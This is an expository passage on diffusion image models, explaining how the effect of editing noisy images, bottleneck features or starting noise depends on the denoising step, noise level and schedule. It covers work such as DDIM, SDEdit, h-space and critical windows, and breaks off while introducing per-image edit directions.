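# How the effect of editing a diffusion model's latents depends on the denoising step

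## What can be edited while a diffusion model denoises

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Stable Diffusion, the open text-to-image model used in many early editing experiments, works this way, as do DALL-E 2 and Imagen. Because the image forms gradually, anyone with access to the model can pause it partway, change an intermediate quantity and let it continue. The result depends heavily on when they make the change. Edits near the start tend to alter the image's layout, while those near the end tend to alter only its detail.

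That raises the question of how the finished image changes when the same edit is made earlier or later, and why. There is also the question of where to make the edit. Researchers use "latent space" for several different quantities inside these models, and it is not obvious that the name fits any of them.

### Adding noise and removing it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method the form that most of the editing work builds on. Training starts from a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise. The mixture at timestep $t$ is

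$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is an array of random numbers with the same shape as the image, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises from 0 to $T$. (Ho and colleagues write $\bar\alpha_t$ for this quantity. The editing papers mostly write $\alpha_t$.) They set $T = 1000$. With their schedule, the image enters the mixture at $t = 500$ with a weight of about 0.28 and the noise with a weight of about 0.96. At $t = 1000$ the image's weight is about 0.006, so $x_T$ is pure noise for practical purposes. The ratio of the two weights, $\sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, is the noise level. It is about 3.4 at the halfway point and over 150 at the noisy end.

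The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\epsilon$. Each round of training draws an image, a timestep and some noise at random, then penalises the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. The network uses the same weights at all thousand steps, so any difference in its behaviour between early and late steps comes from its inputs.

Generation runs backward, from $t = T$ to $t = 0$, so "early" steps are the noisy ones near $T$ and "late" steps are the nearly clean ones near 0.

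### One update of the sampler

Most of the editing experiments use a sampler from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, usually shortened to DDIM. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, write its update as a sum of two parts:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t$$

$$P_t = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t), \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

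Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's noise prediction. $P_t$ is the predicted clean image, found by solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ with the predicted noise in place of the true noise. $D_t$ is the direction back towards $x_t$, which is the predicted noise scaled to the next, lower noise level. Each update therefore estimates the clean image and then adds noise back to it.

For example, suppose $\alpha_t = 0.36$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.64$ (a much bigger jump than a real sampler would make), a noisy pixel has the value 0.1, and the network predicts noise of −0.25. Then the pixel's predicted final value is $P_t = 0.1/0.6 + (0.8/0.6) \times 0.25 = 0.5$, and its next value is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, which is part of the way from 0.1 to 0.5. At the following step the network makes a new prediction from a cleaner input.

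Over a run, $P_t$ acquires large-scale structure first and fine detail last. Ho and colleagues observed this order in 2020, and *Realiz3D* (2026) builds on it.

The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little fresh random noise after every update. DDIM leaves this noise out, so sampling is deterministic and the same $x_T$ always gives the same image. Song and colleagues found that even runs of 20 and 1,000 steps from the same $x_T$ often produced images with the same high-level features and only minor differences in detail. The same $x_T$ leads to very different images when the random noise is added back.

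### Running the sampler backwards

A deterministic sampler can, at least roughly, go in reverse. Dividing the update by $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}$ gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + (\sigma_{t-1} - \sigma_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Each step shifts the rescaled image along the predicted noise by the change in noise level. DDIM inversion takes the same steps with the noise level rising. It starts with a real photograph at $t = 0$ and ends at an $x_T$ from which the ordinary sampler will rebuild the photograph. To edit a real photograph, people invert it, then run the sampler from $x_T$ and make a change during sampling.

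The reversal is approximate. Undoing the step from $x_{t+1}$ to $x_t$ exactly would require the network's prediction at $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is not yet known, so the procedure uses the prediction at $x_t$ instead. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller. On small test photographs with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Song and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. A typical pixel is therefore off by about 12% of the range at 10 steps and about 1% at 1,000.

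### The variables along the way

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) uses a face generator whose images have three colour channels on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels (3 × 256 × 256). A face passes through all of the following as the model generates it.

| Variable | Size | Where an edit enters |
|---|---|---|
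| Starting noise $x_T$ | 3 × 256 × 256, once | Before the first step, so every step inherits it |
| Noisy image $x_t$ | 3 × 256 × 256 at each step | Between two updates |
| Predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ | 3 × 256 × 256 at each step | In both $P_t$ and $D_t$ |
| Bottleneck features $h_t$ | 512 × 8 × 8 at each step | Halfway through the network |
| Individual features | One channel, or one direction across channels | At one chosen layer |

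Shifting the predicted noise changes the result little, because the prediction enters $P_t$ with a minus sign and $D_t$ with a plus sign, so the two changes nearly cancel. In the rescaled update, a shift of $\delta$ moves the result by only $(\sigma_{t-1} - \sigma_t)\,\delta$, which is small when the steps are small. Kwon and colleagues shifted the prediction in both terms and got images almost identical to the originals.

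The items in the last two rows of the table are inside the network, which in this model is a U-Net. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced this architecture for outlining cells in microscope images. The first half of the network repeatedly halves the height and width of its feature maps and increases the number of channels. The second half enlarges the maps again until the output has the resolution the task needs. The diffusion U-Nets that Ho and colleagues built for 256-pixel images work at six resolutions, from 256 × 256 down to 8 × 8. The deepest map is the bottleneck, $h_t$, and the space of such maps is called h-space.

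Skip connections give the expanding half of the U-Net the exact positions that are lost when the first half shrinks the feature maps. At each resolution, the U-Net copies the feature map from the shrinking half and joins it to the map of the same size in the expanding half, so fine spatial information bypasses the bottleneck. *FreeU* (2023) reports that in diffusion U-Nets these copied features consist mainly of high-frequency information, such as edges and texture.

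The bypass limits what $h_t$ can control because the output also depends on $x_t$. Haas and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping the bottleneck features of two generated faces at every step while keeping each face's own noise. High-level attributes such as gender were exchanged between the faces, but the backgrounds were not.

One bottleneck map in h-space holds 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the 196,608 in the image. The model produces a new map at every step, so a 50-step run produces about 1.6 million numbers, about eight times as many as the image contains.

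Finer edits can target individual features in other layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the self-attention layers (which let each position in a feature map draw on every other position) range from 320 channels on a 64 × 64 grid to 1,280 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. A feature may be a single channel of such a layer or a combination of channels identified by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

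### Three meanings of "latent"

The word causes a good deal of confusion here, because the literature uses it for three different things.

In the phrase "latent diffusion model", "latent" means a compressed image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the bits in a digital picture describe detail nobody can see, and that a diffusion model wastes computation on them. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array $z$ and a decoder that turns $z$ back into pixels. Diffusion then runs entirely on $z$. Stable Diffusion works this way, using 4 × 64 × 64 numbers for a picture of 3 × 512 × 512, which is 48 times fewer. All the formulas above still hold with $z$ in place of $x_0$, but the predicted clean image is now a predicted clean $z$, which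 has to go through the decoder before anyone can view it as a picture.

"Latent" can also mean the noisy arrays $x_T$ and $x_t$ that the sampler works on, which is how Ho and colleagues use it. These noise latents are the same size as what the model denoises, whether that is pixels or a compressed image.

And it can mean the activations inside the denoising network, as when Kwon and colleagues call h-space a "semantic latent space".

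In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tried to recover the outline of the main object in a Stable Diffusion image from activations partway through a run. They scored the overlap with the outline in the finished picture, with 1 being a perfect match. At the fifth of 15 steps, the score was 0.84 using the denoising network's activations and 0.15 using activations from the autoencoder applied to the compressed image. At that step, the simple readout they used could therefore find much of the object's outline in the denoising network's activations but little of it in the compressed image.

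There is less of this ambiguity in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators. A GAN turns one code vector into an image in a single pass, and that vector determines the whole image. Kwon and colleagues note that this makes editing convenient, because a direction in code space that adds a smile to one face also adds a smile to others. But finding the code for a given photograph, called inversion, is hard and often changes the person's appearance. Diffusion models are easy to invert but harder to edit. Under DDIM, $x_T$ determines the image much as a GAN's code does, but it is as big as the image, and optimising it directly towards a text description tends to distort the picture or make the wrong change.

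### Prompts and guidance

In a text-to-image model the prompt is one more input to every step. Rombach and colleagues feed it in through cross-attention layers, in which each position of the feature map draws on the words of the prompt. Most such models then strengthen its influence with classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one network both with the condition and with an empty token in its place. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them. In the notation of *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), with $y$ for the prompt and $\varnothing$ for the empty one,

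$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t\,|\,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t\,|\,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t\,|\,\varnothing)\big)$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is 1, the guided prediction is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values move it beyond that point, further from the prediction made without a prompt. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted this technique.

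Guidance makes edits harder to compare. If an edit shifts the predictions with and without the prompt by $\delta$ each, the combined prediction also shifts by $\delta$. If it shifts only the prediction with the prompt, the combined prediction shifts by $s\,\delta$, or $7.5\,\delta$ at a guidance scale of 7.5. Two experiments can therefore apply what looks like the same edit at the same step but differ several-fold in its strength.

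### Measuring a change and finding its cause

Comparing the effects of early and late edits requires a measure of how much an image changed. Pixel differences are a poor measure because moving a picture slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel but hardly anything a viewer would notice. Researchers usually use LPIPS instead, which comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the computation. Both images go through a network trained to classify photographs. At several layers, the procedure weights the channels of the activations, takes the difference between the two images' activations and averages it over all positions. It then adds up the results from all the layers. The 2018 paper calibrated the measure on a large set of human similarity judgements. A score of 0 means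 the images are identical, and a higher score means they look more different. Kwon and colleagues used LPIPS to compare $P_t$ with the original image at every step and track how much of the picture could still change. LPIPS measures only the size of a difference, so a moved object and a new texture could produce the same score.

Finding out which variable caused a change requires an intervention. A probe, the alternative, is a small classifier that predicts some property of the image from the network's activations. With thousands of activations to choose from, a probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so Chen and colleagues also trained theirs on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights. At the last step, the best overlap score for the random copy was 0.30, against an average of 0.85 for the real model. That rules out a fluke but establishes only a correlation, because the activations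 might reflect where the object is without influencing where it ends up.

An intervention changes the activations themselves and keeps the prompt, the starting noise and the random seed the same, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Chen and colleagues also ran this test. Their probes located the main object about as accurately at the last step as at the fifth, but interventions late in the run could not effectively move it. A property may therefore be easy to read from a variable at a late step even when editing that variable at the same step can no longer change the property.

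## Why the effect of an edit depends on when it is made

A late edit cannot move an object, largely because later updates shrink the change that the edit makes to the noisy image. How much of the change remains depends on the noise level at the time of the edit and on how much the training images vary in whatever the edit changes. For Gaussian data, the whole chain of updates has an exact solution, which also explains much of what trained models do. The solution fails where a run must end in one of several distinct alternatives, such as a dog or a cat.

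### From an edit to the finished image

Write $y$ for the rescaled noisy image $x_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, in which the clean image has a weight of 1 and the noise has a weight of $\sigma$. With very small steps, the rescaled DDIM update becomes a differential equation:

$$\frac{dy}{d\sigma} = \epsilon_\theta$$

Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solved an equivalent equation for Gaussian data. Suppose that training images vary independently along a set of components. Each component is a fixed pattern, such as a gradient from a dark left side to a bright right side, and its strength follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$. For one component, $y = x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, and the best estimate of the clean value is

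$$P_t = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\,y$$

If $\sigma^2$ is far below $\lambda$, the estimate is nearly $y$ itself. If $\sigma^2$ is far above $\lambda$, then $y$ is mostly noise and the estimate falls back to the average, 0. The predicted noise is the remainder divided by $\sigma$, so

$$\frac{dy}{d\sigma} = \frac{y-P_t}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\,y$$

and the solution is that $y$ stays proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda+\sigma^2}$ for the whole run.

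That square root is also the standard deviation of $y$ across many runs at noise level $\sigma$. So a run that starts 1.5 standard deviations above average in some component stays 1.5 standard deviations above average to the end, while the standard deviation itself shrinks to $\sqrt{\lambda}$. An edit moves the component to a new position on this scale, and the rest of the run preserves the new position. A change $\delta$ made at noise level $\sigma$ therefore arrives in the finished image as

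$$\Delta x_0 = \delta\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}}$$

An edit inside the network changes the prediction, which shifts the next noisy image, and the same formula applies from there. Because the equation is linear, the effects of edits at several steps add up.

If $\lambda = 0$, the training images do not vary along that direction, and the sampler removes the change entirely. Most of a random change to $x_t$ falls along such directions. Stable Diffusion behaves in much the same way. Wang and Vastola found that perturbing the model along the main directions in which the predicted clean image moved during a run produced real variations of the picture more effectively than perturbing the model in random directions.

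### A coarse component and a fine one

Suppose a coarse component with $\lambda = 100$ and a fine one with $\lambda = 0.01$ have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 in finished images. In this example, the edit is as large as the noise when it is made, so $\delta = \sigma$.

| Noise level and size of edit | Coarse component moves by | Fine component moves by | Coarse, in its own spreads | Fine, in its own spreads |
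|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The early edit changes both components. Relative to their spreads, the fine component moves further than the coarse one. But the layout shifts by 7.07 and the texture by only 0.10, so a viewer comparing the two pictures will describe the edit as a change of layout. The late edit moves the fine component by most of its spread and the coarse one by a hundredth of its spread. Moving the coarse component by a full spread at $\sigma = 0.1$ would take an edit of about 10, a hundred times the size of the noise. Such an edit would put a new layout on a nearly finished picture, giving a trained network an input unlike anything it saw at that noise level in training.

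Whether early or late edits have the larger effect depends on whether the edit's size is fixed in $y$ or in $x_t$. If $\delta$ has the same size in $y$ at every step, later edits have a larger effect on every component, because the square root always rises as $\sigma$ falls. If instead the vector added to $x_t$ has the same size at every step, the rescaling magnifies it at early steps. In the example, the multiplier for the coarse component then falls from 10 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, while the multiplier for the fine component rises from 0.1 to 1.

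The effect of an edit also depends on the sampler. The random sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh noise, which overwrites part of what earlier steps produced. For the same Gaussian data, the multiplier becomes $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, the square of the DDIM multiplier, if the edited run reuses the original run's random noise. The edit at $\sigma = 10$ then moves the coarse component by 0.50 spreads and the fine one by only 0.01. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the coarse component moves by 0.01 and the fine one by 0.50. Random sampling separates layout from detail more cleanly than DDIM does, because the noise added late in the run determines the detail.

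### Why layout comes first in natural images

The statistics of photographs explain why the high-variance components of real pictures are the ones people call layout. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, and the spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the strength of these patterns falls with frequency as a power law, so added noise affects the high frequencies first and the low ones last longer.

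The noise has equal variance at every frequency, so it hides every pattern whose variance is well below $\sigma^2$ and leaves the stronger ones visible. In photographs, variance falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency. A texture that repeats 100 times across the picture has a ten-thousandth of the variance of a gradient that spans it once, the same ratio as between the two components in the example. The highest visible frequency is inversely proportional to $\sigma$, so halving $\sigma$ reveals patterns twice as fine.

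The same multiplier describes the order in which the components of the predicted clean image develop. In the Gaussian solution, $P_t$ contains a fraction $\sqrt{\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)}$ of each component's final value. At $\sigma = 10$, this fraction is 71% for the coarse component and 1% for the fine one. At $\sigma = 0.1$, it is over 99% and 71%. Each component develops mainly around $\sigma = \sqrt{\lambda}$. Wang and Vastola call this order "outline first, details later".

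A feature's variance determines how early it settles, and spatial frequency is a good but imperfect guide to that variance. In face photographs, gender, head orientation, skin colour and background vary more than glasses or hair texture, so they settle earlier, even though gender is not just a matter of spatial frequency.

### How well trained networks follow the formula

Photographs are not Gaussian, but the Gaussian analysis is a good approximation for trained networks at high noise. The details of the training set blur together there, and the best prediction depends almost entirely on the set's mean and covariance. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2024) tested this on three trained models. One makes 32-pixel images of ten kinds of object (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and the other two make 64-pixel images of human and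 animal faces. Above a noise level of 1.08, the Gaussian formula accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the networks' score, which is the predicted noise up to a scaling factor.

That percentage somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because at high noise the input is nearly all noise and any sensible prediction mostly points back along it. A harder test is whether small errors build up over a run. Starting from the same noise, the Gaussian solution stayed close to the real sampler's path until $\sigma$ had fallen to about 1.92 for CIFAR-10 and 4.37 for the two face models. Its finished images reproduced the colour palette, the background and the placement of objects, but reproduced edges and textures less well.

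Wang and Vastola also used the formula instead of the network at the start of the run. For CIFAR-10 they jumped straight to $\sigma = 12.9$, which cut the number of network evaluations from 35 to 25. Image quality was about the same, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID, a standard score where lower is better) of 1.93 against 1.96 for the full run. So in that model, a linear formula is enough for the first part of the run. The result is weaker for larger images. In their 2023 experiments on 256-pixel faces, skipping more than 20% of the steps visibly distorted the images.

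Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, found a similar ordering without any Gaussian assumption. They added noise to an image, denoised it with a trained model and compared the result with the original. When the added noise was above $\sigma = 10$, the two images shared only coarse attributes such as the overall colour scheme. Between 10 and 1 they shared recognisable content, and below 1 they looked the same. They named these ranges the coarse, content and clean-up stages, and give the boundaries as signal-to-noise ratios ($1/\sigma^2$) of 0.01 and 1. Training models with less weight on the clean-up stage improved FID on a face dataset from 7.86 to 6.92, which fits the idea that this stage determines little of what people notice.

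The pattern has held up in newer models. In *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make a model produce its rarer outputs more often, and applied it to one third of the sampling steps at a time. Applying it in the first third varied the composition. Applying it in the middle third kept the composition but varied the structure within it, and applying it in the last third varied only fine appearance. They judged this by looking at example images, so the results support this order but do not measure at which step each stage ends.

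### Where runs commit to one alternative

In the Gaussian solution, doubling the edit doubles the change, and every intermediate outcome is possible. Real image collections, however, have gaps. For example, they contain many pictures of leopards and wolves but very few of anything halfway between, so at some point a run has to move toward a leopard or a wolf.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed a training set of just two numbers, −1 and 1. The best estimate of the clean value, given a noisy value $y$ at noise level $\sigma$, is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. This estimate is usually near 0 at high noise. At low noise it is close to −1 or 1, depending on the sign of $y$. Under DDIM, a run always ends at 1 if $y$ is positive and at −1 if $y$ is negative. An upward push therefore changes the final value from −1 to 1 if it carries $y$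 across zero, and otherwise has no effect on it.

The table gives the share of runs that flip, calculated directly, for an upward push as large as the noise. This share cannot exceed 50%, because half of all runs would end at 1 without the push.

| Noise level and size of push | Runs that flip under DDIM | Runs that flip with the random sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 5% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 1 | 24% | 22% |
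| 0.5 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

In both columns, the effect of a push collapses between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. The Gaussian formula with the same variance ($\lambda = 1$) predicts no such collapse, and would still give a shift of 0.29 spreads at $\sigma = 0.3$. The columns differ at high noise levels. Under DDIM, an early push keeps its effect, so a push works as long as it comes before the sample commits. With the random sampler, later noise mostly erases an early push, so a push has the most effect around $\sigma = 1$.

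Raya and Ambrogioni derived their result for the random sampler. The midpoint between the two alternatives becomes unstable when the clean signal's weight in the mixture reaches 0.6436, or $\sigma \approx 1.19$. Random fluctuations well before that point die away, those near it grow, and those well after it shrink back towards the nearer of the two values. They call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, after the physical process in which a magnet with no preferred direction settles into one. In models trained on real images, they found signs of several such transitions. An early one affected the quality of the whole output, and the paths to individual pairs of images separated considerably later.

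Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, generalised the idea to data made of many groups. Like Choi and colleagues, they considered adding noise to a sample and then removing it, and they proved bounds on which group the result will belong to. For groups of similar shape, the resulting group depends mainly on the distances between the groups' centres. In one example, four narrow clusters lie on a line at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. If the noise is well below 200, the gap within each pair, the sample returns to its own cluster. If the noise is well above 200 but well below 29,800, the gap between the pairs, the sample returns to either cluster in its pair. With still more noise, it can end up in any of the four clusters. Generation starts with high noise and removes it, so it settles the pair first and then the cluster. A critical window is the range of noise over which one such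 distinction is settled.

They then looked for these windows in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of cars with a 500-step sampler, noised each picture up to a chosen step and denoised it again. To check which properties had survived, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The share of pictures that kept the same kind of background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490. Generation starts at step 500, so much of the choice of background happens within the first 20 steps. Agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490, and agreement on how strongly coloured the car was fell mainly between 450 and 470. In a second test on 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, agreement on gender fell from over 80% to about 50%, which is chance level, within four steps.

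Noising and denoising a picture measures how much information about a property is still in $x_t$, but does not show that any particular edit could change that property. Li and Chen's theory also covers only sharply separate alternatives. As they point out, an orange car should turn red or yellow with less noise than it needs to turn purple, which a theory of separate groups cannot express.

However, an image's details can outlast its class. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran the noise-and-denoise test on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They fed the original and regenerated pictures to an image classifier and compared its activations layer by layer. Similarity in the last layer, which reflects the class, dropped sharply near $t = T/2$. Similarity in the first layers, which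 respond to local features, fell smoothly, and beyond that point it was higher than in any other layer. In one case a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree with Ho and colleagues, who had written that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

Their explanation is that images are built in levels, with a class made of parts and the parts made of smaller parts. The evidence for the class comes from many small parts together, so it can disappear suddenly when too many of them become unreadable, while each small part keeps some chance of surviving on its own. This limits the coarse-to-fine account, though perhaps less than it first appears to. A dog's ear is a local feature, but it is much larger than the finest texture. The first layers of a classifier also respond to colour, which can be a very coarse property. The surviving "low-level"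 features may therefore include much that is coarse by the Gaussian formula.

The most recent work, *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (Sakamoto and Sakamoto, 2026), tries to locate the sensitive range from a single run. It measures how much the direction of the next update changes when the noisy image changes slightly. That direction should be unstable wherever several alternatives are closely matched. In three newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, the direction was stable at high noise, then unstable in a concentrated band, then stable again near the end. The position and width of the band varied with the model and the sampler.

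They also tried steering inside the band, using a classifier to push CIFAR-10 runs towards the class "airplane". Pushing at about 10 of the 250 steps, all inside the band, produced the target class 96% of the time. Pushing at 11 steps outside the band produced it 4% of the time, no better than leaving the run alone. But the effective band ran from $t = 70$ to $t = 30$ on a scale of 1,000. On the usual linear schedule, that is a noise level of only about 0.24 to 0.11, well inside the clean-up stage. The pushes may have altered details that a classifier relies on rather than what the image depicts.

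### Noise level as a common clock

Converting that band to noise levels changes how to interpret the result, and the same is true of most claims about timing. The meaning of a step number depends on the schedule, which sets how quickly $\alpha_t$ falls. The derivation above uses only $\sigma$, not the step number.

Two schedules were common in early models. In the linear schedule, which Ho and colleagues used, the noise added per step grows linearly. In the cosine schedule, $\alpha_t$ follows a squared cosine curve. Many newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, use rectified flow, which mixes image and noise in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$, so $\sigma = t/(1-t)$. The table shows where the stages of Choi and colleagues fall on each schedule when all are stretched to 1,000 steps with no further adjustment.

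| Stage | Noise level | Linear schedule | Cosine schedule | Rectified flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | above 10 | 1000 to 675 | 1000 to 936 | 1000 to 909 |
| Content | 10 to 1 | 675 to 258 | 936 to 496 | 909 to 500 |
| Clean-up | below 1 | 258 to 0 | 496 to 0 | 500 to 0 |

An edit confined to the first 20% of the steps falls entirely within the coarse stage on the linear schedule, but mostly within the content stage on the cosine schedule. Two researchers could therefore apply the same edit over those steps and get different results from equally good models. At $t = 400$, the linear schedule is still in the content stage, while the other two are well into the clean-up stage.

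The same problem affects comparisons between the transitions described above. Sclocchi and colleagues put the change of class near $0.5\,T$. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which tracked CLIP's representation of the images, puts it at 0.6 to 0.7 $T$. On the linear schedule, those positions would correspond to noise levels of about 3.4 and 6 to 12, a much bigger gap than the fractions suggest. Another schedule would give different noise levels. Li and Chen's windows look extremely narrow when counted in steps. Assuming their 500 steps were evenly spaced on Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, background agreement drops between noise levels of about 11.5 and 13, and colour agreement drops between about 8 and 10.

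Noise level tracks the progress of denoising better than step number does, but the same noise level can correspond to different stages depending on the data's scale and resolution. A $\sigma$ of 1, for example, marks a different stage for pixels that run from −1 to 1 than for a compressed image. Resolution matters because a broad gradient is easier to detect through noise when more pixels carry it, since the noise averages out over them. Doubling an image's height and width should therefore roughly double the noise level at which its layout settles. Wang and Vastola's real runs left the Gaussian path at noise levels of 1.92 for 32-pixel images and 4.37 for 64-pixel ones, which is consistent with that, although the subjects of the images differed too.

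## Editing the noisy image itself

Editing the noisy image $x_t$ does not require access to the network's internals, because $x_t$ is an array of numbers that the sampler passes from one update to the next. Researchers have edited it by adding noise, fixed directions, or directions computed from the network, and by optimising it towards a goal. Each method requires choosing a step, and that choice limits what the edit can change.

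### Adding noise to a picture and denoising it

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the simplest procedure. The user supplies a guide, such as a crude painting of a bedroom or a photograph with a patch pasted onto it. SDEdit adds Gaussian noise to the guide up to a chosen level, then runs the random sampler from that level to the end. It needs no inversion or editing direction. The main setting is the starting time $t_0$, which ranges from 0, which returns the guide unchanged, to 1, which generates an image from pure noise, without using the guide.

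Raising $t_0$ makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the guide. Meng and colleagues measured both effects on pictures of rooms and buildings. They measured faithfulness by the squared pixel distance to the guide, and realism by a standard comparison with real photographs. *High-Fidelity Guided Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022) reports the same trade-off.

The Gaussian solution explains it. With the random sampler, a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of each component of the guide survives, and the sampler fills in the rest. For the coarse and fine components used as examples earlier ($\lambda = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.01$), the surviving shares are:

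| Noise level added to the guide | Coarse component kept | Fine component kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 3.4 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.01% |

A painting in flat strokes has roughly the right colours in roughly the right places, but none of the texture of a photograph. A noise level between about 1 and 4 works well for it, because the sampler then keeps the arrangement of colours and replaces nearly all the texture.

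Meng and colleagues found that $t_0$ between 0.3 and 0.6 works for most reasonable guides. On the linear schedule of their room and building models, this range corresponds to noise levels of about 1.2 to 6, which fall inside what Choi and colleagues call the content stage. The best value depends on what is wrong with the guide. On face models, Meng and colleagues used 0.45 (a noise level of about 1.1) for painted strokes and 0.35 (about 0.4) for pasted hair or glasses. Pasted patches need less noise because they already contain photographic detail.

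Cruder guides need more noise to give realistic results. When Meng and colleagues reduced paintings of churches from 50 colours to 3, the realism measure worsened from 0.0126 to 0.0233 (lower is better), while the distance to the guide hardly changed. In the extreme case of a completely white guide, only a large $t_0$ gives a realistic result, because every realistic picture is far from the guide.

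SDEdit can also keep part of a photograph unchanged while editing the rest. At every step it overwrites the protected region with the original plus noise at the current level, so the sampler can fit the edited region to its surroundings.

### Adding a fixed direction to the starting noise

SDEdit gives no control over which attribute changes. In GANs, adding a "smile" vector to the latent gives that control, but it is hard to find such a vector for $x_T$. Under DDIM, $x_T$ determines the whole image, so it must contain the information about the smile, but not in a form that is easy to isolate.

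Haas and colleagues tested this with pairs of generated faces, one smiling and one not. For each pair, they subtracted the unsmiling face's code from the smiling face's, then averaged the differences over all pairs. They used DDIM and compared two codes, $x_T$ and the bottleneck features from all steps. The direction in the bottleneck features settled after a few labelled examples, while a similar result with $x_T$ took more than 200.

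They judged this by eye, for one attribute in a face model. The comparison also somewhat favours the bottleneck features, because they are edited at every step, while $x_T$ is edited only once.

Still, a rough calculation suggests that estimating an edit direction in $x_T$ should take many examples. The entries of $x_T$ are independent random numbers with variance 1. If half of all generated faces smile, the average $x_T$ of the smiling faces can differ from that of the others by at most about 1.6, no matter how smiling depends on $x_T$. An average over $n$ pairs of smiling and non-smiling faces has a random error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ along every other direction. With one pair the error is 1.4, so pushing a face towards a smile pushes it nearly as far along every other direction that affects the picture. The error falls to 0.28 with 25 pairs and to 0.1 with 200. If the same push makes one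 face smile and another frown, the average difference is smaller than 1.6 and estimating it takes even more examples.

### Computing a direction for each image and step

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, computed new directions for each image at each step instead of using a fixed one. They based these directions on how the bottleneck features $h_t$ respond to changes in $x_t$.

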